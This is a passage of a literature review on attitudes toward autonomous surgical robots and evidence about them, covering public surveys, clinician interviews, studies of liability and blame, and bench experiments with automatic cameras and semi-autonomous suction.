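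The model shows which opinions go with a favourable attitude to surgical robots, but it doesn't explain why the same person likes an autonomous robot less than a teleoperated one, which is the question that matters for delegation. The definitions also gave no failure rates, so we can't tell how reliable an autonomous robot would have to be for respondents to like it as much as a teleoperated one.

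### Older polls

For *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023), the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022. The respondents came from a randomly recruited panel and were more representative of Americans than Shen and colleagues' sample. If they needed surgery, 40% of respondents would definitely or probably want an AI-based robot to be used, and 59% would not. More men (47%) than women (33%) wanted one, but age made almost no difference.

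The most popular use of AI was skin cancer screening, at 65%. More people wanted the surgical robot than wanted AI to help decide their pain medication after surgery (31%) or a chatbot to support their mental health (20%). The robot wasn't the least popular use among the surgical teams either.

Among people who had heard at least a little about AI-based surgical robots, 50% wanted one, compared with 24% of those who had heard nothing. Publicity may have persuaded some people, but people who already like technology are also more likely to read about it. Four years later, far more people have used AI, so the 40% is not a reliable measure of current opinion.

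Jain and Fosch-Villaronga report that the European Union's Eurobarometer polls of 2012, 2014 and 2017 found low but slowly rising comfort with robots in medicine, and they interpret their own 63% as a further rise. However, the Eurobarometers covered more than 80,000 people, whereas 82% of the Prolific sample were 35 or younger. Given Pew's result, age might matter less than expected, but people who take online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable with technology at any age.

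The table shows how much the description of the robot and the choice of cut-off vary between the main surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | What the robot does | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 50 surgical patients | Semi-autonomous surgery | 56% "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing |
| Palmisciano and colleagues | 107 neurosurgical inpatients and relatives | Partly autonomous surgery | 48% acceptable |
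| Palmisciano and colleagues | The same 107 people | Fully autonomous surgery | 18% acceptable |
| Jain and Fosch-Villaronga | 750 mostly young Europeans | Fully autonomous surgery, with the surgeon absent or only supervising | 63% at least "slightly comfortable" |
| Tyson and colleagues | 11,004 US adults | AI-based robot used in the respondent's own surgery | 40% definitely or probably want it |

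### What people think a surgical robot does

Many people think today's surgical robots operate by themselves, or aren't sure whether they do. *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 508 residents of the United Arab Emirates in the second half of 2025. Although 85% had heard of robotic surgery, only 38% knew that a surgeon sits at a control unit and operates the robot's arms. The respondents were well educated, and almost a third worked in medicine or health care. Patients aren't necessarily better informed. In the Vanderbilt study, 8 of the 50 patients didn't know whether a robot had been used in their own operation. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail, 2026), 69% of 116 US spine patients thought a robot could perform most or all of the surgery.

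The belief that the da Vinci robot operates alone can distort survey answers in either direction. Suppose a woman who believes this says she would refuse "robotic surgery". A researcher will record her as opposed to teleoperation, when she actually objects to autonomy. A man with the same belief who recovered well after a da Vinci robot was used to remove his prostate may happily accept an autonomous robot, because he thinks one has already operated on him, although a surgeon made every movement.

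Brar and colleagues tested whether a short explanation of robotic surgery changes how comfortable people are with it. Their UK respondents, 63% of whom were aged 18 to 24, rated their comfort out of 10 before and after reading that a surgeon operates the machinery from a nearby console. The median score was 7 both times, but the rise in comfort was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The rise was small for most people, and the test could detect it without a change in the median because it compares each person's two ratings.

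The facts about control may not have caused the rise. The passage also listed less pain, faster recovery and greater precision as potential benefits, so it was partly promotional. No comparison group read a different text, and people who rate the same thing before and after reading a favourable text may guess what the researchers hope to see. Watkins and colleagues cite a Swiss survey with a similar problem, in which the share of the public preferring a hospital with a spine robot rose from 50.5% to 64.5% after a live demonstration.

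Better information may not make people more comfortable with autonomous robots, even if it does with today's robots. Brar and colleagues' passage could reassure people who feared autonomy because it stated that a surgeon was in control. People who read an honest leaflet about a robot that sews by itself would learn that the robot does part of the operation on its own, as they had feared.

In the Emirates, people who understood who controls the robot were less likely than the rest to prefer a traditional surgeon (42% compared with 55%), but hardly more likely to prefer robotic surgery (35% compared with 32%). A larger share with no preference (24% compared with 13%) accounted for nearly all of the gap in preference for a traditional surgeon. Elhadi and colleagues' main adjusted analysis found no effect of understanding, but it excluded everyone without a preference, so it left out this difference.

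For *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Medicine*, Stai, Heller and colleagues (2020) surveyed 264 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair. They reported that 55% were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery and that 88% "mistakenly believed" that partly autonomous surgery was already happening. Yet Wu and colleagues count laser eye surgery, hair transplants and knee replacement among the operations in which surgeons have used semi-autonomous robots. By that definition, the 88% were right, and they were wrong only if "surgery" meant a robot cutting and sewing soft tissue inside the body.

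### Health workers compared with potential patients

Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024), in *Robots for surgeons?*, found no clear evidence that familiarity with medicine makes people more willing to have robotic surgery. Their online survey, run from the University of Debrecen in Hungary, had 197 respondents, of whom 86 worked or studied in health care (51 were students) and 111 did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to have an operation in which the doctor used a surgical robot was 4.93 in the health group and 4.68 in the other group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

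Health respondents felt they knew more about the robot and saw less risk than the other group, but the two groups rated its characteristics and reliability about the same. Across the whole sample, willingness correlated most strongly with believing the robot is reliable (0.78), and its correlation with expecting errors was −0.60. These correlations support Shen and colleagues' conclusion about reliability, though people who like robots in general would probably give favourable answers to all of these questions.

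The finding that willingness did not differ is uncertain because the groups' different mixes of men and women could have hidden a modest difference. Men were more willing than women, and the published averages imply that only about 12 of the 86 health respondents were men, compared with about 42 of the other 111. Women in the health group averaged 4.77 and other women 4.30, while men in the health group averaged 5.92 and other men 5.29. Health respondents of each sex were therefore about half a point more willing, twice the overall gap, but this is only suggestive because the health group had so few men.

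Szabó and colleagues' respondents were also young, with an average age of 29, and the researchers didn't report how many, if any, were surgeons. The question about willingness described a doctor using a robot, so a health worker who answered 7 out of 7 may still have been unwilling to let a robot stitch on its own.

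## Interviews on the conditions for delegating

A survey answer such as "somewhat willing" doesn't show the conditions under which the respondent would let a robot place a stitch. Interviews are better at revealing these conditions because people can say yes and explain what their answer depends on.

Researchers have rarely interviewed practising surgeons about autonomous robots. Taghipour, Mostafavinia and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Surgeon Attitudes Toward AI-Enhanced Robotic Surgery*, with 25 board-certified surgeons in Iran. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* is based on interviews with three gynaecologists, two anaesthetists, two nurses and three engineers, who judged drawings and a description of a robot that doesn't exist yet. *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership* (2025) covers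 seven surgeons, three nurses and an anaesthetist at one Turkish public hospital. Their robot was a da Vinci, which has level 1 autonomy, so their views on autonomy were speculative. Wu and colleagues held the longest interviews, at 45 to 60 minutes, with 50 Vanderbilt patients.

Two other projects planned to include surgeons, but no interviews with them seem to be available. The Vanderbilt team interviewed surgical providers as well as patients, according to *Ethical Perceptions of Semi-Autonomous Robot Assisted Surgery* (Varnado, 2025). The project's NIH grant record, *Ethical Approaches to Informed Consent for Autonomous Robotic Assisted Surgery*, lists the views of surgeons and nurses as the first aim. In the UK, a King's College London project planned to film robotic operations and run simulated exercises with surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists, according to the Health Research Authority's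 *Trustworthy Human-Robot Teams Version 1*. It received ethical approval in February 2023.

### A surgeon who watches and can stop the robot

All 50 Vanderbilt patients expected the surgeon to be physically in the room, even if the robot did the work. The Iranian surgeons supported robots that assist or share control but were sceptical about unsupervised ones, particularly in an under-resourced health system. In the gynaecology study, a gynaecologist wanted supervision to continue in case of an unexpected complication. A nurse wanted staff present because patients may be anxious and need reassurance. The nurse's condition would require a person in the room even if the robot never failed.

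The agreement in the gynaecology study is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers told all ten experts beforehand that a physician would supervise the robot and could pause, redirect or retrieve it. The experts were partly endorsing what they had just heard. The researchers also took written notes instead of recording the interviews, and they attribute quotations to three nurses although only two took part, so the differences between the professions may not be reliable.

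In an operating room, this condition requires more than a surgeon's presence. One Vanderbilt patient worried about a glitch that "might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". To prevent that, the surgeon has to anticipate the mistake, and the robot has to halt quickly and safely. A robot that stops while gripping a bleeding vessel should keep its grip, whereas one that is pulling too hard on the liver should reduce the tension. Someone also has to be ready to finish by hand, with instruments already on the table. The gynaecological robot would take commands over a wireless link, so it would need to stop by itself if the link failed.

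The Turkish interviews suggest that surgeons may want control for reasons besides safety. The researchers describe "strategic ignorance", in which staff deliberately hold back from engaging with the robot's capabilities to protect their authority and professional identity. Yet the same staff spoke of the robot with considerable trust, and surgeons experienced its arms as an extension of their own body. A cardiovascular surgeon said that the robot does whatever the surgeon commands, so any mistake is the surgeon's. Trust in a robot that makes no decisions may not carry over to one that chooses where to put a stitch. A general surgeon at the hospital feared that a robot working from commands given in advance might leave no need for a surgeon, and a stop button wouldn't relieve that fear.

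Strategic ignorance is one interpretation of the eleven interviews, but staff also had more ordinary reasons for using the robot little or not at all. One of the seven surgeons had a managerial role and so had never used it. A nurse explained that the health ministry had asked for cancer patients to get priority and that rising costs had led to further restrictions, so staff who treated other patients had fewer chances to use it.

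### Approval of the plan beforehand

A gynaecologist said that a robot should never make "critical clinical decisions without physician approval". The robot in that study would map the womb from a scan, plan a route and travel along it by itself, but it would have to wait for the physician's approval before cutting out a polyp or placing an implant to block a fallopian tube. Some Vanderbilt patients were also happy for a robot to help with planning as long as it worked with a surgeon.

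Bone surgeons can approve a whole plan before the first cut, but in the abdomen an approved plan may no longer fit once the surgeon has moved the bowel. The robot would therefore have to show its intended cut on the live picture and wait for approval, perhaps many times in one operation. Approval is useful only if the surgeon has enough time and a clear enough view to reject the cut. After pressing "approve" 40 times without finding a mistake, a surgeon may stop looking closely.

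### Does constant supervision cancel the benefit?

If a surgeon has to watch every movement and approve every step, the robot seems to save no work. Yang and colleagues raised a similar objection when discussing eye surgery.

Delegation can have aims other than saving the surgeon work. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) favours supervised autonomy because it combines a machine's precise movement with a surgeon's oversight. If the robot sews more evenly than a person, the patient benefits even when the surgeon is as busy as before. This benefit depends on the robot sewing better, and it doesn't help a hospital that is short of surgeons.

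A stronger answer is that supervision can depend on risk. If a robot spends 45 minutes holding tissue and moving the camera and 15 minutes clipping and cutting (invented numbers), a surgeon who gives full attention only to the clipping and cutting is free to think ahead or teach for three quarters of the time. During those 45 minutes, an alarm could warn of excessive force, or the robot could request help when its confidence is low, as some suturing systems do. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) makes the related point that more autonomy needn't mean less human oversight, since staff still choose the robot's task and path, set it up and position the patient.

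It is hard to decide which steps are low risk. The gynaecological design requires approval only for irreversible steps, so the robot would travel through the womb without asking. But the gynaecologist who wanted physician approval for critical decisions also warned that even a small uncontrolled movement inside the womb could cause injury. A better rule would consider how much harm a mistake could do and how long the surgeon would have to catch it. Because a surgeon would have little time to catch a mistaken cut, checking the planned line beforehand is more useful than watching the blade, although it won't prevent a slip.

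None of these interview studies seems to have asked surgeons whether they would look away during a safe step. Even in the gynaecological design, the physician would supervise continuously as well as approving the irreversible steps. Patients might also object to a surgeon looking away. Those at Vanderbilt judged risk by the whole operation rather than by the step, and were more willing to accept a robot for removing an appendix than for brain surgery. They expected the surgeon to stay actively involved throughout any operation.

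### Evidence of performance

The patients Wu and colleagues interviewed wanted to know the rates of success, malfunction and complications. They also asked how long the particular robot had been in service and how often the hospital used it, because they didn't want to be among its first patients. In the gynaecology study, a gynaecologist asked for extensive testing before clinical use, and an engineer stressed that an error of millimetres could matter.

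To satisfy these requests, hospitals would have to record results by subtask. A surgeon can't work out from a 2% complication rate for whole operations how often the robot misplaces a stitch when there is blood on the tissue. Hospitals would also need to record the software version. A robot that has done 500 operations may have done only 10 since its last update, and a patient who asks how experienced it is should be told both numbers.

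Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) add in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that hospitals should check what kinds of mistakes an AI system makes as well as how many. Their white paper for an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons also recommends regular audits, in case the system's performance changes after purchase.

Some patients have to go first, and even an honest surgeon will have only poor statistics to give them. Many of the Vanderbilt patients said they would rely on their surgeon's recommendation, which could make up for the poor statistics. But if the surgeon overrates the robot, a patient who relies on that recommendation may overrate it too.

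### A robot whose next move the surgeon can predict

Interviews have given less attention to predictability than to supervision or testing. The patient who worried about glitches raised it most clearly, also fearing the robot "doing something that is unexpected". The engineers in the gynaecology study asked for real-time imaging and feedback mainly for accuracy, but these would also help a supervisor follow the robot.

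A more accurate robot can be less predictable. If a robot always pulls slightly too hard, a surgeon can anticipate the error and correct for it. A robot that places 99 good stitches and then drives the needle into an unexpected spot is more accurate overall but harder to supervise. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that AI errors may follow less of a pattern than human errors.

The robot could mark where the needle will enter and leave the tissue a second or two before moving the needle, and signal when it is about to switch from one subtask to another. The surgeon could then see that a spot was too close to the edge without knowing why the software had chosen it. Without such a preview, the surgeon can react only after the needle has started to move, and will catch fewer mistakes.

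### Retained manual skill

One Vanderbilt patient asked whether a surgeon who had relied on the robot would "actually know how to finish the surgery" if something went wrong. Others also feared that surgeons would lose their skills. The concern is reasonable, because stopping the robot helps little if the surgeon can't take over.

The surgeons Taghipour and colleagues interviewed, especially the younger ones, also feared losing dexterity and judgement, and they suggested training that combines robotic work, manual work and simulation. *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery* (2026), a survey of surgeons in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found that head physicians were more likely than others to worry about the skills of future generations, though they weren't asked which skills they meant.

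Wu and colleagues cite some evidence that skills can fade. In that research, doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding growths without it. But finding growths is a visual skill, so the result doesn't show how fast surgeons would lose a manual skill such as suturing.

A hospital could ask surgeons to sew, say, one join in five by hand and to practise takeovers on a simulator, because finishing a half-sewn join, with the robot's thread already in the bowel, is different from starting a new one. Trainees would need to learn the manual technique before they supervised a robot. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, quotes the American spine surgeon Ehsan Jazini, who calls the teaching of basic skills "a major concern" for training programmes. If the robot ever becomes clearly better than a person, the patients whose joins are sewn by hand for practice would get the worse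 treatment.

### Informed consent

The Vanderbilt patients thought they had a right to know "who or what is operating" and to refuse the robot. They compared being told about the robot to being told that a trainee will do part of the operation. The comparison is useful because it implies disclosing the operator's role and experience, which a patient can understand without learning how the software works.

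Hashimoto and colleagues similarly recommend that surgeons explain to patients how work and responsibility are divided, how the surgeon can override the system, what the alternatives are and how much training the surgeon has had with it. Jazini told Congdon that he already has a long discussion with patients before robotic surgery and shows them examples.

For bowel surgery, the consent form could state that the robot will place the stitches while a named surgeon watches and can take over. It should also state the most that the robot may do, because a surgeon who has permission to delegate retraction may decide halfway through that the robot could do the suturing too, when the patient is asleep and can't be asked. The right to refuse also depends on surgeons keeping their manual skills, since a patient can't choose a hand-sewn join at a hospital where nobody sews them any more.

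### Whom people blame when a robot causes harm

A gynaecologist among the ten experts thought that deciding who is responsible for a robot's mistake could become a major ethical and legal problem, and the Iranian surgeons asked for national rules. *Surgeons’ perspectives on liability for the use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on six focus groups with 11 surgeons from the European Union and 7 from the United States. The participants accepted that surgeons are responsible when they use AI, and doubted that manufacturers would be held liable.

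The largest study of blame is the iRobotSurgeon survey, which Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) ran throughout 2020 and reported in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*. They recruited 2,191 people in 78 countries through social media and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Respondents read five stories in which a patient is harmed and chose who was most responsible in each: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else. The researchers divided the surgeon's work into deciding whether to operate, planning the operation and carrying it out, and gave these jobs to the robot one after another.

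| What happens | Who makes the decisions | Whom respondents blamed most |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cuts a major blood vessel | The surgeon makes all of them | Remote surgeon, 68% |
| A robotic telescope gives the wrong position for a blood vessel, and the surgeon cuts it | The surgeon makes all of them | Manufacturer, 70% |
| A supervised robot misplaces a spinal screw, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | The surgeon decides to operate and plans, the robot carries out the plan | Manufacturer, 63% |
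| A supervised robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | The surgeon decides to operate, the robot does the rest | Surgeon, 46% |
| A robot can't manage a complication during a cancer operation that it invented | The robot makes all of them | Manufacturer, 37%, then surgeon, 33%, and hospital, 23% |

Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons less as robots take over decisions, but still blame surgeons who made none of the decisions. The researchers connect this to the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex machine fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

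However, the stories don't isolate the effect of autonomy. The share of respondents blaming the surgeon rose from about 24% for the spinal screw (inferred from the published totals) to 46% for the hip, even though the robot had more control in the hip operation. The stories also differ in what went wrong. The telescope and the screw robot both malfunctioned, which gave respondents a reason to blame the manufacturer. Nothing malfunctioned in the hip operation, so respondents may have blamed the surgeon for recommending it. Even in the last story, a surgeon had referred the patient to the robot. A better test would describe the same injury every time and change only who planned the operation and who moved the instruments.

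In the screw story, which is the closest to supervised autonomy, about three quarters of respondents put the main blame on someone or something other than the surgeon. This offers surgeons limited reassurance, because respondents were told that an investigation had cleared the surgeon's programming, and they weren't told whether the surgeon could have seen the screw going astray. After a leaking bowel join, people would probably first ask why the surgeon hadn't stopped the robot.

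The sample leaned towards men, highly educated people and people with medical training. Health workers were somewhat more likely to blame the surgeon, but personal characteristics together explained less than 2% of the differences in whether respondents blamed the surgeon. Respondents had to choose one party, but a court can hold several liable. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that developers may be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn users, hospitals for poor maintenance or oversight, and surgeons for falling below the standard of care. Contracts can shift some of the cost back to the hospital.

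To settle responsibility after an injury, a hospital would need a record of who had control at each moment, what the surgeon could see and when anyone pressed stop. Showing people how the robot makes decisions might also reduce blame. Jamjoom and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed the humans working with an autonomous robot less when the robot was more transparent.

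### Does fear of blame make surgeons less willing to delegate?

It easily could. Take the earlier example of a supervised robot with an uncaught error rate of 0.5%, compared with 1% for stitches sewn by hand. The patient is safer with the robot. Now suppose the surgeon expects to pay *k* times as heavily for a robot's mistake as for one made by hand, in lawsuits, reputation and guilt. A surgeon who thinks only about blame will delegate if

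r × (1 − c) × k < s

If *k* is 3, the left side is 1.5%, and the surgeon sews by hand even though doing so doubles the patient's risk. But if the manufacturer takes nearly all the blame and *k* is 0.25, the same surgeon would delegate to a robot with an uncaught error rate of 3%, three times the rate for sewing by hand. Clear liability rules therefore don't guarantee good decisions, because they also have to leave the surgeon with enough responsibility to keep watching.

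No study seems to have shown that fear of blame makes surgeons delegate less to a robot. The most direct statement comes from a family doctor in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, who would be comfortable with AI making decisions only if the technology company accepted liability, and would otherwise let it only raise flags. Only 3 of the 20 professionals in that study voiced legal worries about going against an AI tool's recommendation, and none of these comments concerned surgical robots. In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (2026), Romanian health professionals who understood liability better were more ready to adopt AI, but this may only be because people who like AI read more about the rules.

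People can worry about liability and still support AI in general. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (2025), on colorectal surgery in Britain and Ireland, found that 76% of respondents had concerns about liability and 76% thought AI would improve patients' outcomes, so at least half must have held both views. Concern about liability may also depend on experience. In an Irish survey, *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery* (2025), 71% of surgical trainees were moderately to extremely concerned about it, while 64% of consultants had slight concern or none. Neither result shows what respondents would do when using an actual robot.

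Fear of blame could even lead surgeons to delegate. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors less liable if they had accepted an AI system's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe the US evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. If jurors came to see robots the same way, a surgeon who turned down a well-tested robot and then sewed a join that leaked might be judged more liable than one who had used it. It is far from certain that they would, because a doctor who takes advice still makes the decision and carries it out, while a surgeon who delegates a stitch has only a moment to stop the robot.

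## Bench experiments in which people work with an automated assistant

Surveys and interviews mostly record what people expect of robots they have never used. In a bench experiment, people work with an automated assistant on a simulator, a plastic or silicone model, or animal tissue. Researchers can time them, count their mistakes and record when they take over from the assistant. No patient is involved, so a bad decision wastes a few seconds of a participant's time but can't lead to a lawsuit.

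Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) provide the best overview in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*. They searched three databases, found 888 records and kept 32 studies in which a robot did part of the work by itself alongside a human operator. The robot controlled the camera in 22 studies (69%) and handled tissue, needles or other objects in the other 10, only one of which tested suction. Most studies (62%) used physical models, and the rest were split evenly between computer simulations and tissue outside the body.

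The review doesn't count how many of the 32 studies used practising surgeons. It describes automatic cameras as helping "surgeons" concentrate on their main task, but one of the two experiments it cites for this had 12 participants without medical training.

### How an automatic camera follows the instruments

To change the view on a da Vinci robot, a surgeon holds down a pedal that disconnects the hand controls from the instruments and moves the camera with those same controls. An automatic camera removes this interruption. Laboratories usually test automatic cameras on the da Vinci Research Kit, a first-generation da Vinci whose control software they can rewrite.

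The software described in *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* (Da Col, Caccianiga and colleagues, 2021) first calculates where the instrument tips are from the angles of the robot's joints. Some other systems locate the instruments in the camera image instead.

The surgeon then uses a pedal to choose the centre of the picture, which can be either one instrument tip or the point halfway between the two tips. Because the camera enters the body through a small cut, it can only pivot around that cut and slide in or out. The software therefore points it along the line from the cut to the chosen centre.

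To zoom, the robot slides the camera nearer or further away. When it follows one instrument, the distance stays fixed at a value between 5 and 15 cm that the surgeon sets beforehand. When it follows both, the distance depends on the gap *d* between the two tips. With the standard settings,

distance to the centre of the picture = 10 cm + 10 cm × (d / 20 cm)

If the tips are 4 cm apart, as they might be during a stitch, the camera sits 12 cm away. If they are 20 cm apart, it moves back to 20 cm to show a wider scene. The surgeon can stop the automatic movement at any time with a pedal, move the camera by hand, and restart the tracking with another pedal.

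Eslamian, Reisner and Pandya (2019) tested a different zoom rule in *Development and evaluation of an autonomous camera control algorithm*. According to *Evaluation of a Voice-Enabled Autonomous Camera Control System* (2024), which builds on their software, the rule divides the picture into an inner zone, an outer zone and a "dead zone" between them. The camera moves in when the instruments are in the inner zone and out when they are in the outer zone, until both instruments are in the dead zone. It starts to zoom only after the instruments have been still for a tenth of a second, so the picture doesn't lurch mid-movement.

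Both systems use the position of the instruments to estimate what the surgeon wants to see. This works well during a stitch. But if a surgeon leaves one instrument holding the bowel and wants to inspect a vessel somewhere else, a view centered halfway between the instruments may show neither properly.

Newer software tries to predict better what the surgeon wants to see. *GRACE Online Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Camera Motion Enhancement* describes a camera that recognises which part of a stitch the user is performing and moves accordingly. Colan and colleagues report that users had a lower workload and less motion sickness than with standard control. *AutoCam* (2025) adds a second, automatic camera, which kept the chosen feature visible 99.84% of the time in a test with six users. This is an excellent result, but a surgeon might still want to see something other than the chosen feature.

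### Automatic and manual cameras compared

Eslamian and colleagues had 20 people, four of them surgeons, try the automatic camera, the usual pedal control, and an experienced operator who moved the camera with a joystick. The automatic camera beat the pedal on perceived workload, efficiency and progress through the task. It also kept the instruments better centred than either alternative. Since most participants weren't surgeons, these results mostly show that an automatic camera helps people who have little practice with the manual one.

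In *SCAN*, Da Col, Mariani and colleagues ran an early test of the Milan system that Da Col and colleagues later gave to urologists. They asked 12 participants with no medical training to move eight rings onto pegs. Participants placed rings faster with the automatic camera than with manual control, and 11 of the 12 preferred the automatic camera. About three quarters already knew the da Vinci or one of its simulators, so unfamiliarity with the manual camera doesn't explain the preference.

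The task suited an automatic camera, though, because a ring counted only if the camera was within 10 cm of the peg, so people using the manual camera had to keep stopping to move it. The abstract mentions the "highest user confidence", but the results cover only which mode people preferred, how difficult they found the task and what disturbed them. People could prefer a camera because it saves pedal presses without being confident that it will show the right thing.

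*SCAN* included a third mode, in which users could either trigger an automatic camera movement or move the camera themselves. This mode was no faster than manual control, perhaps because it needed more pedals and more practice. Users had to choose again for every new view, so their choices would have been an ideal measure of reliance, but the paper doesn't report how often they chose the automatic movement.

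Da Col and colleagues' later experiment is more informative about surgeons. Ten urologists at a Milan cancer hospital (three residents and seven specialists) measured, marked and sewed a piece of pig bowel as if making a new bladder. All had used surgical robots before. After five minutes of practice with the automatic camera, each did the task once with each camera, in random order.

Total time was 34 minutes with the manual camera and 33 with the automatic one, but the time with at least one instrument out of the picture was significantly shorter with the automatic camera. The urologists gave the automatic camera an average of 73 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where a score above 68 usually counts as good. The results behind these averages differed greatly by seniority.

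| Group | Total time with the automatic camera | Time with an instrument out of view | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1 min 49 s shorter | 9 min 16 s shorter | 91 |
| Fellows (less experienced specialists) | 1 min 41 s shorter | 3 min 37 s shorter | 73 |
| Attendings (the most experienced specialists) | 2 min 44 s longer | 5 min 10 s shorter | 57 |

The automatic camera gave attendings a better view by the researchers' measure, yet they worked more slowly with it and rated it below the threshold for good usability. Da Col and colleagues attribute this to habit, since these surgeons move the camera by hand every working day. Alternatively, the measure may be wrong for experts. An experienced surgeon may leave an instrument outside the picture on purpose to get a closer view of the stitch, which the software would count as a fault and correct.

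Each group had only three or four people, so one enthusiastic resident or one irritated attending could have shifted the group's average a lot. No experts judged the finished bladders, so we can't tell whether the attendings sewed better or worse with the automatic camera.

### Preferring the camera that performs worse

*Evaluation of a Voice-Enabled Autonomous Camera Control System* compared an automatic camera with a human assistant, which is closer to the choice in ordinary keyhole surgery. The 20 participants were one experienced robotic surgeon and 19 novices from engineering and medicine. They used the robot's instruments to push the end of a wire into marked holes on a printed board. They could give the automatic camera voice commands, such as to follow the left instrument, or give spoken instructions to a person who moved the camera with a joystick.

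Participants made an average of 7.71 correct insertions per three-minute trial with the human operator and 6.96 with the automatic camera, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.044). Still, 13 of the 20, including the surgeon, preferred the automatic camera. A 13 to 7 split could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that most people would prefer the automatic camera. But at least some participants must have liked a camera that didn't improve their work, which is a reason not to treat preference as evidence of calibrated trust.

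The human operator was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had said to follow instructions and not to add movements based on knowledge of the task. A good surgical assistant moves the camera before the surgeon asks. The researchers expect automatic cameras to fall short of an expert operator.

### Does experience make people less willing to use automation?

Colan and colleagues conclude that experience seems to influence acceptance, with less experienced surgeons benefiting more and giving higher ratings. For this they cite only the study of ten urologists, which ranked participants by how many robotic operations they had performed in the past year. It therefore can't separate surgical experience from practice with the manual camera.

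Results from the few other surgeons in these experiments suggest that the distinction matters. The robotic surgeon in the voice experiment was experienced with the da Vinci and still much preferred the automatic camera. A neurosurgeon who tested a suturing aid, described below, had never used a surgical robot and saved about as much time with the aid as the novices did. Two surgeons are too few to overturn Da Col and colleagues' result, but their results make it harder to believe that senior surgeons dislike automation in general.

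Differences in surgeons' preferences may be at least as important. Colan and colleagues identify matching these preferences as a challenge in 20 of the 32 studies, especially those on cameras. One solution is to let the surgeon set the zoom and the leading hand beforehand, as the urologists could, and another is a camera that learns from experience. In an experiment by Wagner and colleagues (2021) that the review describes, people interacted with the camera less often as it learned, and the operation became shorter. Colan and colleagues take the drop in interactions as a sign of satisfaction. It may also be a better guide to reliance than a usability score, because it measures what people did. But Colan and colleagues warn that such systems often need a lot of tuning for each user, which is impractical in a hospital.

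Automatic cameras might also affect how people learn, which is relevant to some interviewees' fear that surgeons would lose their skills. In *An Experimental Comparison towards Autonomous Camera Navigation to Optimize Training*, 26 novices trained in virtual reality with either a manual or an automatic camera. The automatic-camera group did better afterwards on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, and also seemed to have learned something about where a camera should go. This is mildly reassuring about beginners, but it doesn't show whether surgeons lose skill after years of not moving the camera themselves.

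### Suction

*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (Barragan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest count of takeovers. Ten people, whom the results call "users", not surgeons, practised stitching on a model that simulated bleeding. The da Vinci Research Kit had three instrument arms, but a user could control only two at a time. In manual mode, users had to press a pedal to switch from sewing to suction. In automatic mode, software found the blood in the camera picture and moved the suction tool to it while the user kept sewing.

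Users wore sensors that recorded brain activity and eye movements, and the robot offered suction when a computer model classified their mental load as high, not simply whenever the software detected blood. In a separate test, such a model classified people's mental load correctly about 80% of the time. The software therefore controlled when the robot helped as well as how, which could make the robot harder to predict.

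| Measure | Manual suction | Automatic suction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 486 seconds | 334 seconds |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 35 | 23 |
| Switches to the suction tool per user | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood detected in the picture | 13% | 14% |

In automatic mode, users could take the suction tool back whenever they wanted, but they did so only 0.8 times each on average, which shows that they mostly left the robot alone. The 11.2 switches in manual mode aren't a fair comparison, because without the robot every use of suction required a switch.

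The number of takeovers doesn't show that users trusted the robot, because they had to stop sewing to take over, while letting some fake blood collect did little harm. Barragan and colleagues also don't report whether the robot was failing when users took over, or how often it failed and nobody took over, so the number can't show whether users' trust matched the robot's reliability.

The robot helped by working at the same time as the user. It didn't clear blood better, as the amount of blood in the picture was about the same in both modes. The experiment shows that automatic suction is better than making one person do two jobs, but it doesn't compare the robot with a human assistant at the bedside, who already does the suction in many real operations while the surgeon sews.

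Some of the same researchers ran a similar experiment with people closer to surgery. In *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance*, Yang, Barragan and colleagues (2024) tested the suction tool with nine new surgical trainees, who performed better and reported a lower workload with it. Their eye movements and brain activity also indicated a lower workload, whereas the sensor-based measure in the earlier experiment hadn't differed significantly between modes. The abstract calls the participants "surgeons", although they had only just started training.

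*Controlling Cognitive Demands with Semi-Autonomous Suction Framework for Robotic-assisted Surgery*, a thesis on the same project, adds that on-screen annotations helped users coordinate their actions with the robot. This supports the case for showing surgeons what the robot is about to do.

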